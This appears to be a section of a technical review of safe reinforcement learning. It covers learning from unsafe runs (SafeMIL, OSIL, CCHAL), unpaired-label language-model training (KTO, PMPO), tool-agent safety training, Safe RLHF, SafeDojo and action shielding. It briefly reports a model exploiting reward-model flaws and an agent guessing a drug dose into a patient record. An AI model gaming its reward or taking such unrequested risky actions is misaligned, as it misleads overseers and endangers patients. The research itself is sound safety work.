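Burnwal and colleagues tested the methods on six DSRL tasks with 50 unsafe and 200 unlabelled runs. They report each method's cost minus that of COptiDICE, an offline algorithm that they trained with the true rewards and costs. The table includes T-REX-WBC, which learns a reward that is higher for unlabelled runs than for unsafe ones and uses that reward to weight behaviour cloning.

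| Task | Cloning everything | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Swimming robot, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Point robot, circling | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 106.5 |
| Point robot, goals | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 |
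| Point robot, buttons | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 | 97.2 |

SafeMIL did very well on the three speed-limit tasks, with little or no loss of return. Its results on the navigation tasks were mixed. T-REX-WBC was much safer than SafeMIL on the circling task, and SafeMIL was no safer than cloning all the data on the button task. SafeMIL's average cost on the button task was below the reference policy's, but the cost of its worst runs was far above the reference policy's.

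The value of large bags is also uncertain. With a bag size of K = 1, SafeMIL's loss is the same as T-REX's, except that cost replaces negative reward. Raising K from 1 to 128 made the swimming robot safer, but on the goal task, bag sizes of one or eight led to slightly safer behavior than larger ones.

### OSIL's four steps

OSIL, by the same three researchers, compares single segments instead of bags. It also trains the policy differently, by cloning the unlabelled data while penalising predicted future cost.

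**The encoder.** A network f turns each state-action pair into a vector z of length 1. Training draws together vectors from the same five-step segment and pushes apart those from different segments. For pair i and another pair j from the same segment, the loss is

−ln [e^(z_i·z_j/η) / Σ_k e^(z_i·z_k/η)]

averaged over every such j, where k runs over the pairs in the batch. The product z_i·z_j is 1 when two vectors are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Because η is only 0.1, a pair with a product of 0.9 counts about 3,000 times as much in the sum as one with a product of 0.1. Crossing a hazard zone usually takes several consecutive steps, so giving neighbouring steps similar vectors should help the method assign them similar costs.

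**The comparison loss.** A linear model g turns each vector into a cost between 0 and 1, so the predicted cost of a step is ĉ(s, a) = g(f(s, a)). For a segment τ_N from an unsafe run and a segment τ_U from an unlabelled one, the loss is

−ln σ(Ĉ(τ_N) − Ĉ(τ_U))

If the predicted cost is 3 for the unsafe segment and 1 for the other, the model assigns an 88 per cent probability to the unsafe segment being worse, and the loss is 0.13. If the predicted costs are equal, the loss is 0.69. OSIL trains f and g together on the sum of this loss and the encoder's loss.

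**The cost value.** A critic Q_c(s, a) estimates future cost, as in many Lagrangian methods, but from the learned step costs. Training moves it towards

ĉ(s, a) + γQ_c(s′, π(s′))

for each recorded step, where s′ is the next state. This lets the method penalise a safe-looking action that leads towards a hazard.

**The policy.** With no rewards to maximise, OSIL relies on the unlabelled runs having high returns and stays close to them. The problem becomes

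maximise E_U[ln π(a|s)] subject to E[Q_c(s_0, π(s_0))] ≤ b

where b limits the predicted cost from the starting state s_0. OSIL replaces the constraint with a Lagrangian penalty and minimises

−E_U[ln π(a|s)] + λE[Q_c(s_0, π(s_0))]

Burnwal and colleagues support cloning with a bound on how much return the policy can lose. With γ at 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 20 times the largest advantage of any single action, even if the maximum KL divergence from the policy behind the unlabelled data is only 0.01. The bound explains why they chose this objective but gives little practical assurance.

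On six DSRL tasks, OSIL's costs were comparable to those of a constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) trained with the true rewards and costs. The unlabelled set contained every run that earned more than half the maximum reward, regardless of cost, which made it harder and more realistic than SafeMIL's set of extreme runs. Removing the encoder's loss made the policies less safe on every task except the one with the swimming robot.

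Burnwal and colleagues also found that the learned cost of a run matched its true cost well for the walking robot, the ant and the circling point robot, but only partly for the other three tasks. Replacing the learned cost with the true one barely changed OSIL's results on the speed-limit tasks. On the goal and button tasks, policies trained with the learned cost still had low costs but earned less reward than those trained with the true cost. The model may also have assigned costs to harmless steps, which would explain the lower reward.

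### The multiplier returns without the limit

OSIL combines a learned cost with a multiplier, as PReSa, RLSF and TraCeS do. SIM and TraC were designed to avoid this combination. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) applies a multiplier to the policy's distance from safe expert runs instead of to a cost.

In OSIL, however, the limit b disappears from the algorithm. An ordinary Lagrangian method uses the limit to adjust the multiplier, but OSIL sets its multiplier by a different rule:

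λ = λ̄ / average of e^(Q_c(s_0, a_0) − Q_c(s_0, π(s_0)))

where a_0 is the recorded action and λ̄ is a constant chosen in advance. (The paper writes α for the multiplier.) If the recorded action has a predicted cost of 10 and the policy's action has one of 12, λ is 7.4 times λ̄. If the policy's action has a predicted cost of 8, λ falls to 0.14 times λ̄. The rule compares the policy with the data, whatever the cost limit is.

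The comparison also reflects the effect of only one action, because in both Q-values the trained policy chooses every action after the first. If that policy drives recklessly for the rest of the run, both values are high but their difference may be close to zero, in which case λ stays near λ̄.

Putting b back wouldn't be enough to enforce a real limit, because the learned costs have no fixed unit. For example, adding 0.1 to the predicted cost of every step leaves all comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged. A limit of 25 hazard steps therefore has no equivalent on the learned scale unless someone records true costs, or at least yes-or-no labels, for some runs. Also, unlike in PPO-Lagrangian, there is no measured cost to correct the multiplier if the critic underestimates the danger.

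The constant λ̄ therefore largely controls how cautious the policy is. Burnwal and colleagues set it to 0.01 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.005 for navigation. On the circling task, their rule gave safer policies than a fixed multiplier, but the results were sensitive to λ̄. A user without recorded costs or a simulator would have no direct way to choose it.

### What "nearly 2.8x" measures

The OSIL paper states that its method outperforms the best baseline by "nearly 2.8x", in a figure caption that doesn't name the measure. The context suggests that the number refers to a rescaled cost averaged over the six tasks after a million training steps. On this scale, 0 is the cost of the CDT reference policy and 1 is the maximum cost of a run. (This is not the same as DSRL's normalised cost.)

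The ratio therefore compares how far the two methods' costs are above the reference policy's cost, not the costs themselves. Suppose the reference policy has a cost of 20 and the maximum is 220. A baseline with a cost of 76 scores 0.28, and a method with a cost of 40 scores 0.10. The baseline's score is 2.8 times the method's, but its cost is only 1.9 times as high, and the method still exceeds a limit of 25.

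A policy with a score of zero isn't necessarily safe either. It can match CDT and still exceed the cost limit, as CDT often did in TraC's comparison.

The SafeMIL paper's claim that its method is 3.7 times better than the best baseline has similar problems. The 3.7 is the median of six ratios of excess cost, which range from 0.12 on the circling task to 29.88 on the ant task. Dividing by a number near zero inflates the ant ratio. If the reference cost on that task were 10, the actual costs would be about 36 and 11, a ratio of 3.3 instead of 30. The ratio has no clear meaning on the button task, where the differences are negative.

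### Avoiding failed runs only where they diverge

Islam's doctoral dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), proposes a method that deals with harmless steps more directly. The method, critical contrast hierarchical apprenticeship learning (CCHAL), gives more weight to decisions where successful and failed runs differ, and less to those where they agree.

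For each recorded step, the method finds the most similar states in successful runs and in failed runs, and compares what the demonstrators did there. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. If robots steer around a hazard 90 per cent of the time in successful runs and 30 per cent in failed runs, the divergence is 0.21. On open floor, where they drive straight ahead equally often in both, it is zero. The method only compares runs that started with a similar level of risk, so that a difficult start doesn't count as a bad decision.

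A second score estimates how much each decision contributed to the run's outcome by spreading the run's quality rating over its steps, with similar values for similar state-action pairs. CCHAL combines both scores into one weight. It clones only the successful runs and uses the failed ones as negative examples when it learns a reward. The weight has no cut-off, so CCHAL avoids some steps more strongly than others.

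Islam tested CCHAL on three sets of hospital records, where the failure was septic shock, and on data from a tutoring system. CCHAL scored higher than all the baselines on the tutoring data and two of the hospital datasets. On the third, it matched the best earlier method on two measures and scored higher on two others. These are classification scores such as F1, calculated on existing records. They don't measure how many patients would develop septic shock under the learned policy, and the tests involve no cost limit.

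Applying the idea to unsafe robot runs would require changes, because CCHAL needs labels showing which runs succeeded, whereas SafeMIL and OSIL have only unlabelled runs for comparison. CCHAL could also miss mistakes that happen early. If successful runs never come within a metre of a hazard, no successful states resemble the last few steps of an unsafe run, and the nearest ones might be on open floor.

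### Wrong labels

People may mark safe runs as unsafe by mistake. Burnwal and colleagues tested how such mistakes affect OSIL on the circling task by replacing 20 per cent of the unsafe set with runs from the unlabelled set. OSIL got worse as the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 50 per cent, but at 20 per cent it still did better than the other methods.

Random errors of this kind make the two datasets more alike without changing which steps look dangerous. In the earlier example, 20 per cent wrong labels lower the share of hazard steps in the unsafe set from 6 to 5.5 per cent. The gap to the unlabelled data shrinks from 2.5 to 2 percentage points, so hazard steps still stand out. SafeDICE would be less accurate because it would subtract the wrong amount, raising its estimate of the share of hazard steps in the safe part from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

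Consistent errors are more serious because they bias the comparison. If a reviewer marks every run with sudden braking as unsafe, the agent may learn not to brake. A larger dataset labelled the same way would only reinforce this.

Marking runs as bad for different reasons also causes problems. In a further test on the circling and goal tasks, Burnwal and colleagues used an unsafe set that included low-reward runs as well as high-cost ones, and an unlabelled set with every combination of reward and cost. None of the methods learned a safe policy. Burnwal and colleagues note that a robot can earn little reward in many ways, such as standing still or driving in circles, and a small set cannot cover them all. SIM and TraC also put high-cost and low-reward runs into one bad set, but they use recorded rewards and costs to identify the good runs.

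### When most unlabelled runs are unsafe

If only 6 per cent of the unlabelled runs are safe, the unlabelled and unsafe datasets are almost identical. In the running example, hazard steps make up 6 per cent of the unsafe data and 5.7 per cent of the unlabelled data. SafeDICE can still recover the correct share of hazard steps in safe runs, 1 per cent, if its estimates are perfect. But it divides by 1 − q, which is 0.06, so errors in those estimates grow about 17-fold. If the estimate for the unlabelled data is 5.8 per cent instead of 5.7, the result is 2.7 per cent instead of 1.

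OSIL's comparisons also become less informative as the share of safe runs in the unlabelled data falls. When half the unlabelled runs are safe, a randomly chosen unsafe run has a higher cost than a randomly chosen unlabelled one about 75 per cent of the time. When 6 per cent are safe, this falls to 53 per cent, only slightly better than chance.

SafeMIL uses large bags to make it likely that each unlabelled bag includes a safe run. Burnwal and colleagues prove that if a share p of the unlabelled runs is safe, a bag of K runs contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 99.9 per cent for p = 5 per cent and K = 128. They conclude that the unsafe bag has the higher true cost with the same probability, provided that all unsafe runs have similar costs.

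That condition matters because a few safe runs barely change the average of a large bag. Suppose unsafe runs cost 88 on average and safe ones 12, as in the SafeMIL data for the goal task, and costs within each group have a standard deviation of 20. If only 5 per cent of the runs in the mixed bag are safe, the average costs of the two bags differ by only 3.8. The unsafe bag then has the higher average cost about 90 per cent of the time, rather than 99.9. The unsafe bags are also all drawn from the same 50 runs. The average cost of 50 such runs has a standard error of 2.8, so an unlucky selection could erase most of the difference, however large the bags are.

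A developer could gauge how serious the problem is by labelling a small random sample of the unlabelled runs. Suppose the developer gave 200 runs a yes-or-no label, as many as Haroon and Fleming used, and found 12 safe ones. The developer could then estimate that roughly 3 to 9 per cent of the unlabelled runs are safe, which would give SafeDICE an estimate of q. The agent could also imitate the 12 safe runs directly.

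## Safe and unsafe trajectories in training language-model agents and robots

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a complete answer is also a trajectory. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. An agent that uses tools, such as a model that can send emails or edit files, has longer trajectories that include the tools' outputs. A robot's trajectory is one episode of camera images and movements.

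Luck matters less when a language model only writes an answer than when an agent uses tools or a robot handles physical objects. Writing a token only adds it to the text, so the same tokens always produce the same answer. Hoang and colleagues' propositions require that a policy that never gives bad answers exists, and one does as long as every prompt has at least one good answer. With tools, an agent that guesses which file to delete may guess right, and a label based on the outcome would then reward the guess.

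### Learning from answers marked good or bad

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models on human judgements, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable. The method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, is named after the two psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired it.

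For a prompt x and an answer y, KTO measures how much more likely training has made the answer:

r = ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

It compares r with a reference point z₀, the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference policy. This is the average of r over the model's own answers. The loss is

λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a desirable answer
λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for an undesirable answer

where σ is the sigmoid function, β sets how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights that TraC borrowed. Suppose β is 0.1, z₀ is 1 and r is 5, so the answer is about 148 times as likely as under the reference policy. With both weights at 1, the loss is 0.40 if the answer is desirable and 0.60 if it is undesirable.

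KTO's loss differs in shape from TraC's, which takes the logarithm of the sigmoid. The table shows how strongly three losses push down the score of an undesirable answer, where the score is β(r − z₀).

| Score of the undesirable answer | No sigmoid | TraC's form | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (already unlikely) | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 (strongly favoured) | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

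TraC pushes hardest against the bad answers that the model is most likely to give, whereas KTO gives them almost no weight because they may be mislabelled. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that this can also make KTO neglect examples that are hard to learn but necessary. In a safety setting, those could include examples of a harmful behaviour that the model has learned during training.

KTO's form worked better in their tests. They trained a model with about seven billion parameters and scored it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

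| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with TraC's form of loss | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO without a sigmoid | 42.0 | 6.1 |

KTO did well even when trained on only one answer from each pair, so its performance didn't depend on comparing the two. These tests measure ability, not harm. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on the same kind of unpaired label to make reasoning models more factual.

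Safety tasks may also need different weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the desirable set between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable set, because scores on most benchmarks depend more on giving good answers than on avoiding bad ones. They suggest that giving the undesirable set more weight, as TraC did, may work better for preventing toxic text.

### Why unlimited penalties damage a model

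Without a bound (last row of the table), the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6 to 6.1, although GSM8K stayed slightly above its starting level. Removing the sigmoid also removes the bound on desirable answers, so the penalty on bad answers may not have caused the whole drop.

That penalty is dangerous because it pushes harder on a token as the token becomes less likely. A language model gives every possible token a numerical score and turns the scores into probabilities. If training lowers ln p for a token with probability p, the push on that token's score is 1 − p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.9999 when p is 0.0001. Penalising p itself would give a push of p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to about 0.0001 for the same two values of p.

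Most tokens in a harmful answer are ordinary words. Training against the answer makes all of its tokens less likely, and because the model uses the same weights for all text, this also affects harmless answers. Good examples with similar wording can offset some of the effect, but a penalty that never weakens will eventually outweigh them.

### What bad examples add

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, kept the unbounded penalty and added a counterweight. Their method, PMPO, aims to

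maximise α E_good[ln π(y|x)] − (1 − α) E_bad[ln π(y|x)] − β KL(π_ref‖π)

The first two terms match Hoang and colleagues' cloning objective, with α as the weight on good examples. PMPO also penalizes KL divergence from the reference policy, with weight β, instead of bounding the penalty on bad examples. This divergence grows without limit as the model's probability of giving one of the reference policy's answers approaches zero, so a large enough β stops the penalty on bad examples from pushing their probability to zero.

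A small example shows how large β must be. Suppose the reference policy gives safe and helpful answers 50 per cent of the time, refuses 20 per cent of the time and gives harmful answers 30 per cent of the time. Only the harmful answers count as bad, and the model learns from them alone (α = 0). The best policy gives each kind of answer with probability proportional to the difference between β times its share under the reference policy and its share of the bad set.

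| β | Safe and helpful | Refusal | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3.33 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| 2 | No best policy | | |

With 30% of answers bad and β = 2, the value for harmful answers is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, so training can improve the objective forever by making those answers rarer. The right β is 1 divided by the share of bad answers, here 1/0.3. With that setting, PMPO subtracts the bad part from the whole, as SafeDICE does. In many of Abdolmaleki and colleagues' tests, half the samples counted as bad, so the right β was 2, which is what they used for learning from bad samples alone. Without the KL term, training on bad samples alone could quickly collapse.

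Cloning the good answers would also produce exactly the policy at β = 3.33. With unlimited data and correct labels, bad examples therefore add nothing to the good ones, so their value depends on what the available data lack.

A robot-stacking experiment used a dataset of 140,000 episodes, many of them poor. A learned value function marked individual steps in the first 40,000 episodes as good or bad.

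| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning all episodes | 24 |
| Cloning good steps only | 27 |
| Cloning all episodes, plus good steps | 26 |
| Cloning all episodes, minus bad steps | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The robot had too few good steps to learn from those alone, but it could learn from the bad steps what to leave out of the larger set. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong. The labels also applied to single steps, so it was much clearer which steps were at fault than it would be with labels on whole runs.

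The gain was smaller in a test with Gemma 2B, a small language model. For each of 500,000 prompts, the model wrote four answers, and a reward model marked the best two as good and the other two as bad. The model learned faster from both sets than from either one alone. But training on both also made it the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its answers then got worse according to GPT-4, an independent judge.

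*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated navigation around obstacles. One agent treated each failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended up, and it got stuck. Another learned only from its failures and improved slowly. Combining the two methods worked best.

### Tool-using agents

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) applied DPO to whole trajectories of tool use. The trajectories came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but carry a risk. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without specifying the new dose.

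Plaut ran 27 models on every task, which produced 3,888 trajectories. Two of those models also scored each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The safety score reflects how likely and how severe the risks were, not just what happened. This makes it less likely that a trajectory is labeled safe because of luck, since an agent that guesses a dose can get a low score even if the guess is right.

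Each training pair consisted of two trajectories for the same task whose scores differed by at least 2. Plaut trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on half the tasks and tested them on the other half. The judge that scored the tests always differed from the one that scored the training data, to keep the models from learning one judge's quirks.

Before safety training, the four models were helpful but unsafe. One judge scored them between 2.17 and 2.69 for helpfulness and between 1.39 and 1.74 for safety, while GPT-5 scored 2.49 for helpfulness and 2.62 for safety. In the metformin task, one model guessed a dose of 1,500 mg and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose. Its safety score on the task rose from 1 to 3, and its helpfulness score fell from 3 to 2.

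Plaut compared safety training alone, helpfulness training alone, one followed by the other in each order, and both at once. Across these setups, the more a model gained in safety, the more it lost in helpfulness (R² = 0.77). About 84 per cent of the safety gain survived subsequent helpfulness training, but almost none of the helpfulness gain survived subsequent safety training.

The trade-off wasn't already present in the training trajectories, where safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01) and some trajectories scored well on both. It may come from how Plaut combined the two goals. When training on both at once, Plaut's method preferred the trajectory with the higher average score, so a trajectory that scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness tied with one that had the scores reversed. The labelling rule in SIM would count the first trajectory as bad, however helpful it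 was. Plaut didn't test such a rule, and also notes that the combined dataset was much smaller than the others.

Other studies try to make labels on whole trajectories more precise:

- *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) has a language model compare two complete trajectories and choose the safer one. A single score can miss the difference between an agent that refuses at once and one that follows a malicious instruction for several steps before stopping. The drawback is that one trajectory wins even if both are unsafe.
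- *SafeMobile* (2025) trains an agent that operates phone apps on pairs of good and bad trajectories, with weights that emphasise high-risk actions. Suppose a trajectory has five taps, and the one that confirms a payment has a weight of 4 while the others have a weight of 1. That tap then accounts for half of the total weight, so it gets more of the blame than the harmless ones.
- *SafeAgent* (2025) places agents in simulated risky situations and trains them to choose a known safe action at each step. This is close to behaviour cloning with labels on actions.

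### Safe RLHF: a learned cost and a limit

None of these methods sets a limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets one by combining a Lagrange multiplier with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. One network learned a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learned a cost from the safety judgements.

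Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more reliable. Annotators agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, but only 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference. Methods that ask people for a single good-or-bad label covering both reward and safety may therefore get less reliable labels.

The safe and unsafe marks also give the learned cost a meaningful zero: training makes it positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. OSIL's learned cost has no such anchor. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of zero or less for every answer, which is the same test that a safety label applies. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

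E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d is an adjustable safety margin. The average can hide harmful answers, as it can in a CMDP.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the update for the multiplier as

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ

where J is the excess over the limit and α is the step size. With α at 0.1 and an excess of 0.5, λ rises by about 0.05 if it starts at 1, but only by 0.0005 if it starts at 0.1. After a long safe period has brought λ down, it therefore reacts slowly to new harm.

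Over three rounds of training, the share of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful. Some of the improvement probably came from new prompts, since researchers attacked the model before the second and third rounds and added the successful attacks to the training data. In a separate comparison, seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and safety than the adjustable multiplier.

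Later work has changed the constraint or the way of enforcing it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other successors, including HC-RLHF and SafeDPO. It describes HC-RLHF as replacing the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and SafeDPO as solving the constrained problem with supervised learning.

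SafeDPO comes closest to combining labels with a cost limit. KTO, PMPO and Plaut's experiments have no such limit, and none of the three studies checks its trained models against a stated maximum cost. The objectives in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, *SafeMobile* and *SafeAgent* also lack a cost limit. Therefore, no label-based study covered here shows that a language-model agent stays within a given cost limit.

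### SafeDojo: a multiplier for robots

*SafeDojo* (2026) keeps an explicit cost and multiplier for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Trying unsafe movements could break the robot, so training happens in a world model, a network that predicts video of what would happen next. A classifier estimates task success from the predicted images, and a second network estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step.

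Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of trajectories from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. SafeDojo samples 16 at a time and gives trajectory i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean r)/σ_r − η (c_i − mean c)/σ_c

where σ_r and σ_c are the standard deviations of reward and cost within the group, and η is the Lagrange multiplier. After each group, η rises or falls by 0.05 times the difference between the average cost and a limit of 0.2.

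Dividing by the standard deviations changes the penalty for one unit of cost within a group, measured in reward, from η to ησ_r/σ_c. With η at 0.2 and σ_r at 0.1, the penalty is 1 if σ_c is 0.02 and 0.1 if σ_c is 0.2. The same multiplier can therefore penalize cost ten times as heavily in one group as in another, unlike in an ordinary Lagrangian, where the penalty per unit is fixed.

The multiplier also has little time to adjust, because SafeDojo uses only 20 to 100 updates. If the average cost is 0.3, η rises by 0.005 per update, or by 0.1 over 20 updates. The results therefore depend heavily on the starting value, and choosing it is much like guessing a penalty in advance. On one task, raising the starting value from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the share of runs that finished the task without a collision from 38 to 58 per cent, but at 0.6 the share was only 26 per cent.

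The cost, which replaces the usual total, is the average predicted contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps of a trajectory. A trajectory with three steps of certain contact and no risk elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the limit, but any collision in the tests counts as a failure. On the task just mentioned, the finished policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, yet 28 per cent of its test runs had a collision. According to the paper, meeting the limit on predicted cost doesn't establish that the policy meets the original constraint in use.

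SafeDojo did better than the other methods in most comparisons. The simulated tests had two levels, the first with obstacles near the target object, as in training, and the second with obstacles elsewhere along the robot's path. The real-robot results come from five tasks with ten trials each. "Safe success" means finishing the task without a collision.

| Method | Task success, level 1 | Safe success, level 1 | Safe success, level 2 | Safe success, real robot |
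|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning collision-free runs | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% | 10% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 43.3% | 14% |
| WMPO (world model, reward only) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 18% |
| SafeVLA (cost constraint, no world model) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 49.6% | 70% |

Its lead over SafeVLA in safe success shrank from about 8 percentage points on the first level to about 0.1 on the second. The first row also shows, as the simulated navigation tasks did, that a policy can break a limit that every run it copied had met. Averaged over the level 1 tasks, the cloned policy collided in about 36 per cent of runs, compared with 27 per cent for SafeDojo.

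This comparison doesn't settle whether a multiplier works better than labels, because the cloned policy learned only from safe runs. SafeDojo's world model and safety network learned from 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of tasks, half of which included a collision. TraC could use the same trajectories as its desirable and undesirable sets, but the experiments include no method that trains the policy directly on both sets.

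## Shielding: blocking unsafe actions before they are taken

Labels and multipliers change what an agent learns, so an agent that hasn't learned enough can still act unsafely. A shield is a separate component that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. It works from the first step of training, even if the agent picks actions at random, but it needs a model of what each action can lead to.

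### Rule, model, game and filter

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield in four steps:

1. They write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) requires a water tank to hold less than 100 litres at all times.
2. They describe the environment with an abstract model. It lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities, and it can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety.
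3. They turn the rule and the model into a game against an imaginary opponent, who picks the worst outcome that the model allows. An algorithm finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the opponent does.
4. They install a filter that passes an action only if all its possible outcomes stay within this safe set.

For example, suppose a robot moves on a floor divided into two rows of four cells, with A1 to A4 directly above B1 to B4. A4 is a pit that the robot must never enter. A3 is icy, so the robot may slide from there into A4 whatever it does. A2 is a steep ramp that leads only to A3. From any other cell, the robot can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. The algorithm starts with all eight cells and removes the unsafe ones in several passes.

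| Pass | Cell removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A4 | The rule forbids it |
| 2 | A3 | Every action there may end in A4 |
| 3 | A2 | The only way off the ramp leads to A3 |
| 4 | None | Every remaining cell has a safe action |

The safe set is A1 and the whole bottom row, so the filter blocks moving right from A1 and moving up from B2, B3 and B4. A simpler check that blocked only moves into the pit would let the robot onto the ramp, where no action could guarantee its safety.

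The water tank requires the same planning ahead. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 2 litres per second can flow in while nothing flows out. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, since a tank holding 94 could reach 100 before the valve can close.

The filter can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action with a safe one after the agent has chosen. The second method also works for an agent that has already finished training.

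### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one action available. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then produce a violation that the agent can't prevent. Neither result depends on the learning algorithm.

Both results depend on the model and the rule. If the model leaves out the ice, the shield lets the robot drive up the ramp and slide into the pit. If the model includes ice but the floor is dry, the shield blocks a harmless route. If a person is standing in B3 but the rule covers only the pit, the shield allows a collision. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable.

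They tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, a submarine video game and the water tank. The shielded agents kept to the rules, did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and usually learned faster. In one grid world, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward. Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took 2 seconds or less, but these were small problems. The game used to compute the tank's shield had only 602 states.

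Newer software can create the model so the user doesn't have to write it. In the grid-world tests reported in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but broke the rules throughout training. Shielded agents in a lava world broke the rules only a few times and reached high rewards early.

### Allowing a small risk

A shield of this kind blocks the ramp even if the robot slides into the pit only once in a million attempts, because the model doesn't include probabilities. In some situations, every action carries some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore calculate the risk of each action, meaning the lowest probability of an accident that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows an action if

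δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

With δ at 0.5, the shield allows any action whose risk is at most twice that of the safest available action. If the safest action has a risk of 1 per cent, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2 per cent, and if the safest has a risk of 40 per cent, it allows up to 80 per cent. But if one action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any.

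In Jansen and colleagues' main test, the agent played Pac-Man, collecting dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The researchers learned the ghosts' behaviour from observation and calculated risks over the next ten steps. The table shows results over 300 training games, with larger mazes for larger numbers of ghosts.

| Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield | Time to compute the shield |
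|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man, although the shield still raised the average score.

The δ-shield also loses the guarantee on total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that its risk values assume the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards, so a series of bad choices can still make an accident likely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent chooses twice between a safe action and one with a 10 per cent chance of an accident, then faces an unavoidable 10 per cent chance of an accident. At each choice, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 10 to 19 per cent, which a shield with δ at 0.5 allows.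 An agent that takes both risky actions has an accident 27.1 per cent of the time, exceeding a limit of 20 per cent.

One remedy is to track how much risk the agent has already taken. If the risk limit is 20 per cent and 10 per cent is unavoidable, the agent's actions can add at most 10 percentage points. The first risky action adds 9, so the shield blocks the second.

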